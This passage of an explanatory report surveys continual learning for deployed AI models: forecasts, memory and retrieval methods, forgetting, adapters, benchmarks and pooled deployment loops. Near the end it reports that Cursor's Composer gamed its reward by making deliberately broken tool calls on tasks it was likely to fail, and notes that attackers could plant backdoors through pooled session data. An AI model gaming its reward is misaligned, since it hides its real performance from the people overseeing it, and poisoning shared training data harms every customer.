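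Patel was building on Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Forecasters usually divide AI progress into more computing power and better algorithms. Millidge thinks that much of what they credit to algorithms comes from better data, meaning data chosen to match the tasks that people test. Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025, has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, but is vastly better, and Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge compares Llama 2 to a child who has wandered in from the jungle and Qwen3 to a child whose parents have prepared it for one exam since birth. If the children are equally talented, the second does far better on the exam, even if none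 of the questions are familiar.

Companies were paying doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers, which reminded Millidge of the expert systems of earlier decades, when programmers wrote specialists' knowledge directly into code. Millidge took the models' continued need for so much help as a sign that they lacked "the critical core of learning" that an AGI must have. Millidge relied mainly on experience in the field, but proposed a test that could settle the matter. Researchers would train a 2022 architecture and a 2025 architecture on both 2022 data and 2025 data, with the same computing power, and see where the gains come from.

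Figures from a paper by Gundlach and colleagues, which commenters on Millidge's post discussed, seem to contradict him. The paper traced a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency to specific algorithms, out of an estimated total of about 22,000-fold over 11 years. Taken at face value, that leaves at most about a threefold gain from data. But the paper measures how well models predict a fixed body of text, which would not show the effect of data aimed at particular tasks. One of its co-authors said in the discussion that it does not explain improvements in capabilities more broadly.

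Even if Millidge is right, both halves of Patel's dilemma are open to doubt. Teaching common skills in advance could be worthwhile even for a model that learns quickly, because the developer pays once and every user benefits. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools but thinks people underrate how much of a job is specific to one company. A developer that expects continual learning in a few years also needs something to sell until then. Another reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast suggested that training on many different environments may be how models learn to learn. This could be tested by checking whether models trained on more environments pick up unfamiliar tasks faster with no further training.

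AGI could still be near without human-like learning if the training pipeline could teach models to do most jobs, or if AI automated AI research first.

Patel's own forecast weakens the dilemma more than any of these replies do. In the same essay, he predicts that continual learning will arrive by degrees, as in-context learning did after OpenAI's GPT-3 first showed its power. If so, for years models will learn some things on the job and still benefit from practising others beforehand, and a company can pay for both without contradicting itself. The need to teach skills one at a time does show that the models of 2025 learned slowly and carried less over from one skill to another than a person would.

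### How far behind people models are

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, considers poor generalisation the most fundamental problem. In a November 2025 conversation with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he described how a model that does very well on hard tests can still fix a bug by introducing a second one, then bring back the first when the user complains. Sutskever suspects that companies, without quite meaning to, design RL environments that resemble the tests on which they want good scores. He compares the resulting model to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorised every technique, and thinks a student who did well after 100 hours would probably have the better career.

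People's advantage could come from evolution, which might have built in much of what we need for seeing and moving. Sutskever doubts that this explains skill at mathematics or coding, which did not exist until recently, and concludes that people may have a better way of learning. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours without anyone scoring each attempt, because the teenager can already sense how well it is going. In RL, a value function estimates how well a task is going partway through. Without one, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets any signal. Sutskever expects value functions to make RL more efficient but thinks they only speed up what RL can already do, so they would not fix poor generalisation.

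Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, also saw obstacles that would take years to remove. In *AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with Patel, he called RL terrible, though better than the alternatives, and argued that model collapse prevents language models from learning as people do. Model collapse is the loss of variety that occurs when a model trains on its own output. This is a serious problem if learning from experience means going back over one's own thoughts.

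Greenblatt thinks the difference is a matter of degree. In this view, people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly, sometimes because a colleague tells them, and adjust after very few examples. A developer could train a model in the same way, using RL with feedback from users and from the model's own checks. Models judge their own work less reliably than people do, especially when training rewards them for getting a favourable verdict, and they need more examples to learn. Greenblatt saw models improving at both.

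Greenblatt and Sutskever agree that much depends on self-judgement and efficient learning, but disagree on whether better versions of current methods will be enough. Even a difference of degree can be very large. If Patel's later estimate of a millionfold gap in sample efficiency is right, closing it would take 20 years if models' efficiency doubled every year, and six if it improved tenfold every year.

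Models may not need to match human learning efficiency. Greenblatt estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and expected companies to train models with 10²⁷ operations soon. One such training run would equal about 3,300 lifetimes, so an AI that learned as efficiently as the best people, both per example and per unit of computing power, would become vastly superhuman almost at once. Greenblatt infers that useful AI needs much less than full human efficiency, and that AI will probably automate AI research before reaching that level, by using far more data and computing power than any person could.

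The comparison depends on how much the brain computes, and Sutskever suggests that neurons may compute more than we think. They would have to compute thousands of times more to cancel the difference. A more practical limit is data. A model can't make good use of 3,300 lifetimes of computation without something worth learning from, and for much of office work nobody has recorded that data.

### Whether automated coding comes first

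Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, agreed with most of Patel's June essay but disagreed about the order of events. Kokotajlo expects AI to become superhuman at coding first, which would speed up the search for better algorithms. AI would then take over the rest of AI research and speed it up further, so a form of continual learning that seemed likely to arrive in 2032 would arrive later in the same year as the superhuman coder. *AI 2027* imagines developers adding a training run on new data every week and eventually every day, with the data increasingly drawn from real work, until AI researchers find a more elegant method.

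This would require at least four years of research to be done in about one, since Kokotajlo's median date for the superhuman coder was early 2028. By the formula for partial automation, even infinitely fast AI could achieve that only by taking over at least three-quarters of the research. Coding alone may not make up that much of it, so the forecast relies on AI automating the other parts soon after.

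Patel replied in December that the plan requires too much of the automated researchers. People have looked for the algorithm behind general learning for most of a century, and Patel found it very implausible that AI without a child's ability to learn would find it. Patel also thought the companies' behaviour showed that they doubted the plan themselves, since they were teaching models to make consultants' slides, which automating AI research doesn't require.

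The point about slides is weak, because companies need products that pay for the research. The other objection is stronger, but an inventor does not need the ability that the invention provides. Programmers who would lose to any grandmaster wrote chess programs that beat every grandmaster. Patel's objection would hold if AI research requires judgement that people acquire over months of failed experiments, because models that cannot learn from their failures would then never become good enough at research to solve continual learning. Patel had revised this view by November 2026, after a year in which AI took on much more of the research.

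## How a deployed model can keep learning

Methods for helping a deployed model keep learning differ mainly in where they store what it learns. A lesson can stay in the input, go into a file that a program later puts back into the input, go into a small extra set of weights, or change the main weights. Each successive option frees up room in the input but makes the lesson harder to inspect or undo.

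### Longer context and automatic summaries

The simplest method is to make sessions longer, so that more of the record stays in the input. By early 2026 several companies offered context windows of one to two million tokens. Two million tokens is about 25 novels, according to Transformer. Models have also become better at finding things in long inputs. In one test, a model must reproduce a particular one of eight similar passages hidden in a long conversation. According to OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 96% on conversations of half a million to a million tokens, compared with 74% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

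Every step costs more as the input grows. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra, so an agent that read a full million-token window from scratch at each of 100 steps would cost $1,000. Reusing the computation from earlier steps makes this much cheaper, but the window still fills up. The program then replaces the record with a summary, a process developers call compaction.

A summary can leave out the reason for an earlier decision, as Patel found with Claude Code. The losses build up because each new summary condenses the one before. If each summary keeps 90% of the details that will matter later, about 35% remain after ten.

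### Two hundred days in one window

Suppose a job produces a million tokens of experience a day, counting messages, documents, failed attempts and corrections. After 200 working days, the total is 200 million tokens. If the context window holds one million, notes have to compress the record 200 to 1, which leaves 5,000 tokens, or about 3,700 words, for each day. But the model also needs room for the current day's work, which would fill the window by itself. If notes may take up only a tenth of the window, the ratio rises to 2,000 to 1, which leaves fewer than 400 words for each day.

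This may be less severe than it sounds. Much of a working day repeats earlier days, and few employees could write 400 useful new words about their job every evening for a year. Choosing the words is harder, especially when much of what a worker knows is tacit.

A window 200 times longer would remove the need to choose, but reading it once from scratch would cost $2,000 at OpenAI's price.

### Notes, files and retrieval

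A file store has no such limit. All 200 million tokens would take less than a gigabyte on disk, and a program can search them and put only the relevant passages into the input. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It changes only text outside the model, and that text lasts until somebody deletes it. Each use requires a search and adds the retrieved tokens to the input.

Retrieval fails when the model does not search when it should, or when the search returns a record of an old mistake without the lesson. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) makes the second point, that retrieving raw text does not guarantee better behaviour, and proposes a system with two loops. The inner loop updates stored knowledge as experience comes in, and the outer loop adjusts how the system manages its memory based on how well it then performs. Like *Prosaic Continual Learning*,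 the paper treats changes to the main weights as optional.

Keeping a model's weights frozen protects what it learned in training, but its notes can still interfere with one another. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes an agent that repairs programs and rewrites its own instructions after feedback. If all its tasks share one memory, a rule it learned from bugs at the boundaries of a range may end up in its instructions for sorting problems, where it does harm. The researchers therefore measure gains on the current kind of task together with changes on all the others.

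Written notes, unlike weights, can be moved to another model and are easy to correct. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents with frozen weights learned from feedback produced by their ordinary work, and the stores they built up remained useful when researchers gave them to a different model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* contrasts a harmful document, which an operator can delete, with a harmful pattern in the weights, which nobody knows how to remove reliably. A developer could go back to an earlier copy of the weights, but would lose everything the model had learned since.

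### Whether models improve with practice

To measure how well any of this works, two groups built tests in 2026 that track improvement over many attempts. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) has six kinds of work in which early tasks contain information that helps with later ones. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database whose tables have cryptic names and whose prices are sometimes in cents and sometimes in dollars. It may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and reformats columns, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

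A strong model could do well here without learning anything, so they run each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start on every task. Gain is the improvement as a share of the room there was to improve:

gain = (score with experience − score from fresh starts) / (maximum score − score from fresh starts)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 from fresh starts and 55 with experience has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. The best system in the study had a gain of about 25%.

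| How the system keeps experience | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the input | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.4 |
| Claude Code, with automatic summaries | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.6 |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.3 |
| Full history in the input | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| Notepad that the model rewrites | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.5 |
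| ACE, an edited playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.8 |
| Notepad that the model rewrites | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.3 |

The finding that plain context beats managed memory is based on these figures, which support it for the notepads and ACE but hardly for Mem0. Mem0 matched the full history in gain, though not in total score, and the margins of error on both were wide. The comparison also favours the full history because each sequence has only tens of tasks. Over 200 days, a model could not keep everything in its input, and the question would be which of the other methods loses least.

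Agents held on to early wrong beliefs about the database even when feedback showed that their answers were wrong. Agents with notepads kept old knowledge best when conditions changed but took in new information more slowly, while the reverse was true of agents with the full history. In a task on epidemiological studies, no system learned much, although experts had confirmed that there was something to learn. The models tested were from spring 2026. They still led Snorkel AI's leaderboard in the autumn, so the leaderboard doesn't yet show whether newer models learn better.

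The other test does include newer models. Epoch AI has models play Earthborne Rangers, an obscure board game in which a player explores a wilderness and can reach up to 21 objectives. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play the opening segment once. The models get the rulebook and a directory for notes, and are told that only the last few playthroughs count.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the best models' scores stayed about level over 30 playthroughs, far below an expert's 20 objectives. Every round of the game brings fatigue, which uses up the player's cards. Experts incur about 0.6 a round and random play incurs 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 incurred 2.1 and did not get better at avoiding it. They also kept trying similar decks. A strategy guide written by an experienced player raised scores by only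 2 to 3.5 objectives, which suggests the models had trouble using good notes as well as writing them. A later, more detailed guide helped more.

Epoch AI now measures learning by comparing a model's better score in the last two of ten playthroughs with its better score when it plays only twice. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, these learning scores were around zero or negative in July. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other leading models gained two to three. Epoch AI also tested people, 13 of whom finished. Since GPT-6 Astra's release, the best models have on average beaten the median person.

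Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human player had used the same trick, so this was legitimate play, but Epoch AI has since banned the card, which makes the test a better measure of skill at the whole game.

An outside audit of the July version found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with anecdotes. Epoch AI accepts that the set-up probably understates how much models can learn. Two other findings are relevant to how a model might learn over a year on the job. Going from 10 playthroughs to 18 added little, at least for the models tested that summer, and a longer context did not always help. GPT-5.5 scored 13 percentage points better when the program summarised at 250,000 tokens than when it waited until the window was nearly full, whereas Claude Fable 5 scored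 12 points worse.

### Why training on new material erases the old

Changing the weights would avoid the limits of the input, but developers then face catastrophic forgetting. A network with two inputs and two weights shows how it happens. Its output is the first input times the first weight, plus the second input times the second weight. Task A presents the inputs (1, 0) and requires the output 2. Training sets the weights to (2, 0), which solves it. Task B then presents (1, 1) and requires −1. Both inputs are active, so the training program lowers both weights equally until they reach (0.5, −1.5), where the output is right. The network now solves B, but its answer to A has fallen from 2 to 0.5.

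The weights (2, −3) would have solved both tasks, but training on B missed them because B's penalty doesn't include errors on A. In *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues sort the classic remedies into three families, all of which work on this small network.

Replay mixes stored examples of task A into the training on task B, and the weights then end at (2, −3). Other methods protect important weights. The best known, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty for moving a weight away from its old value, in proportion to how much the old task depends on it. Task A depends only on the first weight, so the first weight stays at 2 and the second falls to −3. The remaining methods freeze the old weights and give each new task its own weights.

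Replay requires the developer to keep old data and continue training on it. Protecting important weights gets harder with each task, because more of the weights matter to earlier tasks. A network that grows with each task also has to identify the current task. Besides forgetting, networks can lose plasticity, meaning that earlier training makes them worse at learning new things.

### Whether forgetting is still catastrophic

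In the small network, training on B damaged A only because the two tasks share an input. Unrelated tasks overlap less in a very wide network than in a narrow one, which is one reason to expect large models to forget less. Lampinen argues in Infinite Faculty that continual learning research spent years on the wrong problem partly because it used small networks. Later studies found that wider networks and networks with more pretraining forget less. Even when performance on an old task collapses, the inner layers often still hold the relevant information, and retraining the output layers restores performance fairly easily.

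Lampinen's most persuasive evidence is that companies already train models in successive stages on very different material, which would not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the previous one.

This shows that a few long stages can follow one another without disaster. It is weaker evidence about thousands of small updates from customer use, because developers choose the material for each stage, often keep the model close to its previous version with a penalty, and can discard a run that goes wrong. Transformer also mentions some evidence that larger language models might forget more. Lampinen does not think the interference has gone away, but considers it a more important weakness that language models, after training on a huge number of tasks, still cannot learn a new field as efficiently as one would hope. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts, by contrast,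 learns the next one faster.

In-context learning may help a deployed model learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. The idea is that a model that can tell from its input which task it is facing will confine its weight changes to that task. Stephanie Chan presented tests of this idea in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, a talk at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026.

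### Low-rank adapters

A low-rank adapter adds a relatively small number of new weights to a model and trains only those, leaving the main weights frozen. Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million numbers, and ordinary training may change all of them. An adapter adds the product of two thin tables, for example 4,096 × 16 and 16 × 4,096, which together hold 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many.

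A developer trains an adapter on examples of the desired behaviour. The result is a file that, according to Transformer, is no bigger than a short phone video, and removing it restores the original model. Google's Vertex AI platform lets customers adapt Gemini models in this way. Adapters suit narrow adjustments, such as a house style or a document format, but work poorly for large changes of skill. An adapter also works with only one model, so when the developer releases a better one, the customer has to train the adapter again, whereas a file of notes can be reused.

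### Periodic fine-tuning on deployment data

Periodic fine-tuning changes the model's main weights in batches. The developer collects material from deployment, such as transcripts, corrections and test results, filters it, trains the model on it, tests the result and releases it as a new version. The lessons are then available in every session and take up no room in the input. Continued training costs far less than training a new model, though the developer has to check each time that nothing important got worse.

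Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology developed Synapse, a method for training a language model on new events, Inc. Russia reported in November 2026. Synapse uses another language model to turn the events into news articles, questions, and examples of right and wrong answers, and then trains the target model on them. To test the method, the researchers invented elections, typhoons and football championships between 2030 and 2035, so that no model could have seen the facts in training. Llama 3.1 then answered 74% of questions correctly, against 63% with one of the best alternative methods, and Gemma 3 answered 79% against 54%. The gains were largest on questions that require connecting several events. But, as is typical, the updated models sometimes got exact figures wrong, such as the wind speed in a hurricane, and searching a database worked better for those. It makes sense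 to store general patterns in the weights and keep exact figures in a written record.

The deployment loop would probably run on some version of this method, with the added problem of merging what many copies have learned.

### Weights that change during use

Some researchers want to remove the boundary between training and use. In test-time training, some of the model's weights change while it processes its input. One version resets those weights before the next input, so the changes don't last, and it is mainly a way to compress a long context.

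Self-distillation can move a lesson from a model's input into its weights. The model first answers with the lesson in its input, and training then adjusts the weights until it gives much the same answers without the lesson. Nobody has to write a reward function or a set of tests, which makes the method attractive for the office tasks Patel had in mind.

Other groups design networks in which some weights change more readily than others. Google's Titans design pairs a frozen core model with a small memory module that updates its own weights when it encounters surprising input. Nested Learning, also from Google, arranges weights in layers that change at different speeds, so that fast ones take in new information and slow ones keep the old. The idea resembles one theory of the brain, in which the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and the cortex absorbs them gradually.

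The largest published model of this kind, HOPE, had 1.3 billion weights, while estimates for Gemini 3 Pro are around a trillion. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that such models probably just forget a little less. Liu mainly objected that people still prepare the data and decide when to train the model, while a person at work has to notice what is worth learning. Ali Behrouz, the lead author of Nested Learning, also doubted that it would be enough.

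In November 2026, Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues at six US universities let a model edit its own weights directly, without any training. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that in each session, a model with 27 billion weights received those weights, its graded answers to practice maths problems, and a workspace where it could test an edit up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it. In eight sessions, it submitted three edits. The best raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller models in the same family either made no edit or made edits that broke them.

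Every session began from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. To keep improving over many sessions, a model would have to build each edit on the one before, and forgetting would appear as the edits build up.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues from recent research that models that keep learning by updating their weights may be closer than people assume. If these methods scale up and there is no other major obstacle, the path to AGI would be shorter than expected. Most of the supporting experiments have used models far smaller than the ones people use.

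### Different methods for different changes

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), by researchers at UC Berkeley and elsewhere, compared eight methods on equal terms, starting each from the same open model with 8 billion weights. In one experiment, the model learned three unrelated tasks in turn, with 500 training examples for each: using software tools, answering finance questions, and answering biology questions. A method that rewrites the model's instructions raised the finance score by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. Self-distillation was the only method that finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. The version tested pulled the model towards its own previous answers as it learned each new task.

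Another experiment tested whether the model could replace outdated facts. The team took four snapshots of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026, trained the model on 500 facts that had changed between one snapshot and the next, and checked whether it kept facts that had not changed. Self-distillation struggled because the pull towards earlier answers that protects old skills also preserves outdated facts. RL replaced the facts most effectively but was sensitive to noise in the reward.

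In a third setting, the model worked inside an application that its own earlier actions kept changing. Whether it learned through an edited playbook or ordinary fine-tuning, the model did better than one with no learning at every task length, although success still fell as tasks grew longer.

The team concludes that instructions and notes alone are not enough in most of these settings. That result depends on a small model reading the notes, and Epoch AI's board game results suggest that stronger models get much more out of them. If Lampinen is right about scale, the weight-changing methods may also work better in a large model than they did here. The firmer finding is that continual learning takes several abilities. A worker has to keep some things, replace others and know which is which, and none of the eight methods did all of that well.

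### The cost of personal weights

Even if a method worked perfectly, giving each user a separately updated model would be expensive. The hardware has to read a model's weights from memory to produce each token, but one read can serve thousands of users at once, so providers process many sequences of text together in a batch and split the cost. Patel, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, calculates that a model like DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese open model that uses only part of its weights for each token, runs efficiently only with batches above 2,400 sequences. A user with private weights can't share a batch with other users, which Patel estimates could make computing 100 or more times less efficient.

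At OpenAI's price of $50 per million output tokens, an agent that writes 100,000 tokens a day costs $5 a day. If a hundredfold penalty raised the price by the same factor, the agent would cost $500 a day, more than many employees cost.

A large organisation could have its own weights at close to the normal cost. If 600 people each had four agents running at once, their work would fill a batch of 2,400. Adapters are cheaper for everyone else, because all users can share a batch through the frozen main weights and the hardware only has to add each user's small tables. Whether personal learning becomes affordable for individuals therefore depends on how much of what a model needs to learn about a person will fit into an adapter or a file. Nearly all of a person's preferences and procedures may fit.

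### What companies had released by December 2026

Most chat products, including Claude, now have memory features that store text outside the model. In OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, GPT-6 Astra can also keep notes from one context window to the next instead of repeatedly compressing everything into one summary, and it can search earlier windows for details the notes left out. OpenAI released this as an experimental option in September and planned to make it the default within weeks. Customers can also adapt some models by fine-tuning.

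None of these products changes the main model's weights between releases. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes the same split in business practice, where many teams already save useful memories, study records of past work and revise their agents' instructions, with a person approving the changes. Routine updates to the weights are rarer because a team would first need good ways to protect privacy, limit forgetting, guard against deliberately poisoned data and undo bad updates. Gradient Flow guesses that such updates will start in high-volume, valuable work with clear feedback.

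Two people at Anthropic had predicted faster progress. In August 2025 Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. The publication Transformer reported both remarks in January 2026, along with speculation that Anthropic knew something others did not.

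With less than four weeks of the year left, Douglas's prediction has not come true as most people would understand it. No leading company has announced a general model whose weights keep improving as it works. In August, Bostrom still saw AI as unable to learn continually, and in the summer Patel was writing about continual learning as something yet to arrive. Douglas did not define "satisfying", and someone who counts written memory could point to Claude Opus 5.5's five extra objectives in the board game. But that gain came from ten attempts at a task with a clear score, which is far less than a new employee's first year involves.

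Amodei's remark has held up better, partly because it set no date. In three months, learning scores in the board game rose from about zero to between two and five objectives, though the models were still taking notes in much the same way. Better models took better notes and used them more, as Lambert had expected. If that continues, part of the problem will prove easier than it looked. The harder part is making lasting changes to the weights of a large model, and the evidence for that still comes mostly from small models and short sequences of tasks.

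## Growth from experience pooled across deployed copies

A company that could update a model's weights from customers' use could also pool what copies learn in different jobs. Patel thought this deployment loop could lead to a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". In December 2025 Patel expected the loop to drive most of the progress beyond human-level AI, ahead of AI that writes better software or designs better chips. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) relies more on the research loop and forecasts superintelligence by 2030, but the two loops could run at the same time.

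### From one job to every copy

In a version that Millidge suggested to Patel, agents do jobs, then bring what they learned back to a "hive mind" model, which trains on all of it in a batch. Each agent could be a specialist that combines a common core of reasoning ability with the knowledge its job requires. Sutskever told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he imagines a superintelligence starting out like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but is eager to become a programmer or a doctor.

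For the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel sketched how this might work by the end of 2027. Someone works with an AI for a week and then gives it a thumbs up or down. After a thumbs up, the company trains the shared model on what the AI learned that week, perhaps by self-distillation. The new model can handle work slightly beyond what its developers trained it for, so it gains experience with that work, and its range widens with each round. In this way, a model could move from checkable tasks to tasks that nobody can score automatically.

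### Where the loop can break

The coding tool Cursor already runs a narrow version of the loop. Its Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept or reject. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) gives a simplified version of the scoring, in which an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. A suggestion is therefore worth making only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed at most two hours to release a new version and collect data for the next update. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users probably accepted about as many suggestions as before, with fewer interruptions.

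Cursor then applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects billions of tokens of usage data, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, checks that nothing important got worse, and releases the new version. In a test on live users, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users' dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

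The loop needs a reliable signal of success, and Composer learned to exploit flaws in Cursor's. Cursor at first discarded attempts with an invalid call to a tool, such as a command that reads a file. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded attempts didn't count against it. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the reward. Such faults would probably last longer in jobs where it takes months to see whether the work was good.

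Cursor also has an unusually large amount of data about one narrow objective. Patel observes that the successful systems of this kind have all learned the same thing from millions of users. A person may learn plenty from a single session, but models learn so inefficiently from weight updates that one session is not enough to improve them. The local knowledge that makes an employee valuable comes in these small amounts.

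Customers may also refuse to share what a copy learns. Pathways AI expects companies to pool experience across their own departments, but thinks privacy and security concerns will prevent pooling between firms. Each company would then have its own loop, and large firms would gain the most. Patel expects AI companies to counter such refusals by subsidising customers who allow training on their sessions, or by withholding the best models from those who don't.

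Customers can teach a shared model opposite lessons. If one law firm wants short contracts and another wants every contingency spelled out, the model has to learn which firm wants which. Lessons that don't conflict can still interfere with each other. According to Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, Thomson Reuters found that light fine-tuning of commercial models improved the tasks it cared about but made other abilities worse.

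Pooling also gives attackers a way in. A malicious user could fill sessions with examples that plant a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. With frozen weights, the manipulation affects only the session it happens in, but if the company trains on that session, the damage could reach every customer.

Finally, the company has to combine many updated copies into one model. The simplest method is to average their weights. Suppose two copies start with the weights (0, 0). One learns a lesson that moves the first weight to 2, and the other learns a lesson that moves the second weight to −3. The average is (1, −1.5), which keeps half of each change. Adding the two changes gives (2, −3), which keeps both in full. But if one copy moves the first weight to 2 and the other moves it to −2, both methods return it to 0 and both lessons are lost.

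Real models have far more room for separate lessons. Pathways AI reports that averaging fine-tuned copies often preserves a large part of their gains. It suggests a cycle in which users' copies diverge and the company merges them again. Patel thinks merging may be harder than updating one user's weights but expects companies to manage it eventually.

### What the loop needs in order to accelerate

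A simple model gives the condition for the loop to speed up. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured its exponents for a general-purpose model. Let E be all the experience that deployed copies have brought back, and let the quality of the shared model be Q = E^a. New experience arrives at a rate proportional to Q^γ, where γ measures how much more work people give to a better model. Then

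dE/dt ∝ Q^γ = E^(a·γ)

When E doubles, experience arrives 2^(a·γ) times as fast, but the next doubling requires twice as much of it. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1 − a·γ) times as long as the one before. The doublings speed up if a·γ is above 1 and slow down if it is below 1, even though the model keeps improving. The condition a·γ > 1 has the same role as r > 1 in the research loop.

With a = 0.5, doubling the experience makes the model 1.41 times as good, and the loop accelerates only if γ is above 2. That means a model that is 10% better would have to attract over 21% more work.

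An obstacle that stays the same size slows the loop but doesn't change whether it accelerates. If only a tenth of customers share their sessions, every doubling takes ten times as long, but a loop that would have accelerated still does. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* makes a similar argument about the research loop. A shortage of human data might make every step 50% longer, but if each step was going to be shorter than the last, it still would be.

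Demand is a different kind of limit, because γ must fall as AI takes over more of the available work. Sutskever thinks broad deployment could bring very rapid economic growth, but adds that the world is big, its parts move at different speeds, and regulation might hold deployment back.

### Diminishing returns to deployment

Patel doubts that a will be large. The first thousand copies working as consultants would each learn a great deal and the next thousand less, and he asks whether the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed. He suspects the gains will follow a power law in the number of copies.

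Suppose the error rate falls as n^(−0.1), where n is the number of copies. Going from a thousand copies to a million would roughly halve the errors, since 1000^(−0.1) is about 0.5, and halving them again would take a billion copies. If we treat n as a measure of experience and quality as the inverse of the error rate, a is 0.1 and γ has to exceed 10, which means each halving of errors would have to bring in more than a thousand times as much work.

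A commenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast's website thought the tail of rare cases might be short in consulting but very long in other jobs. For example, even the billionth copy of an AI researcher might see something important that all the others had missed. The commenter also argued that automating all of a job is worth far more than automating 90% to 99% of it.

Because of this second point, a small improvement in quality could be very valuable. If a job has 20 steps and a model gets each one wrong 2% of the time, it finishes without an error 67% of the time. Halving the error rate raises that to 82%. Near the point where employers can stop checking the work, they might give a slightly better model far more of it, so γ could be very high for a while. It would fall again once most employers had switched.

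The model also treats quality as a single number, so it doesn't show how much breadth the loop could add. If a thousand copies in each occupation learn most of what matters there, a million copies spread over a thousand occupations would give one model most of the practical knowledge of them all. Patel's original scenario, in which AI becomes superintelligent without better algorithms, requires only this one large jump, not a loop that keeps accelerating. Greenblatt pointed out in a reply to Patel's June 2025 essay that the jump might not be rapid if learning efficiently from few examples takes a great deal of computing power.

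### Whether the leader would pull away

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, Patel asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, what would happen if a rival's model learned every job first. Nadella agreed that it would be "game set match" if a single model were the most widely deployed, saw all the data and learned continually. He did not expect this, because several models were already competing even in coding. He compared them to databases, where different products serve different uses, and expected any advantage from data to stay within particular fields, regions and types of customer.

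Patel's December essay also argued against a runaway leader. He expected the first version of continual learning to be weak, with human-level learning perhaps 5 to 10 years further off. Rivals would try the new feature, work out how it was done and soon release something slightly better. Diminishing returns would limit what the leader gained from more users.

By August 2026 he was emphasising the opposite tendency. He predicted that the returns to being ahead would accelerate once deployment became part of training, because the best model would get more users, harder work and more useful feedback. He also expected customers to get locked in. A programmer can now start a project with Codex and finish it with Claude Code, but replacing a model that has learned from months of work with a company would be like firing an experienced employee and training a new one.

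The two positions are partly compatible. Rivals can copy a method within months, but they can't see the leader's customer sessions. How much those sessions improve the leader's model depends on the exponent a. A company with twice its rival's experience would have a model 41% better if a is 0.5, but only 7% better if a is 0.1. So the diminishing returns that would stop the loop from exploding would also keep the leader's advantage small.

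Customer lock-in doesn't depend on pooling experience across copies. A customer might stay with a model that is no better in general than its rivals because the customer's copy has learned about the company. This argument is strongest if that knowledge is in the weights, since the customer could take written notes to another model.

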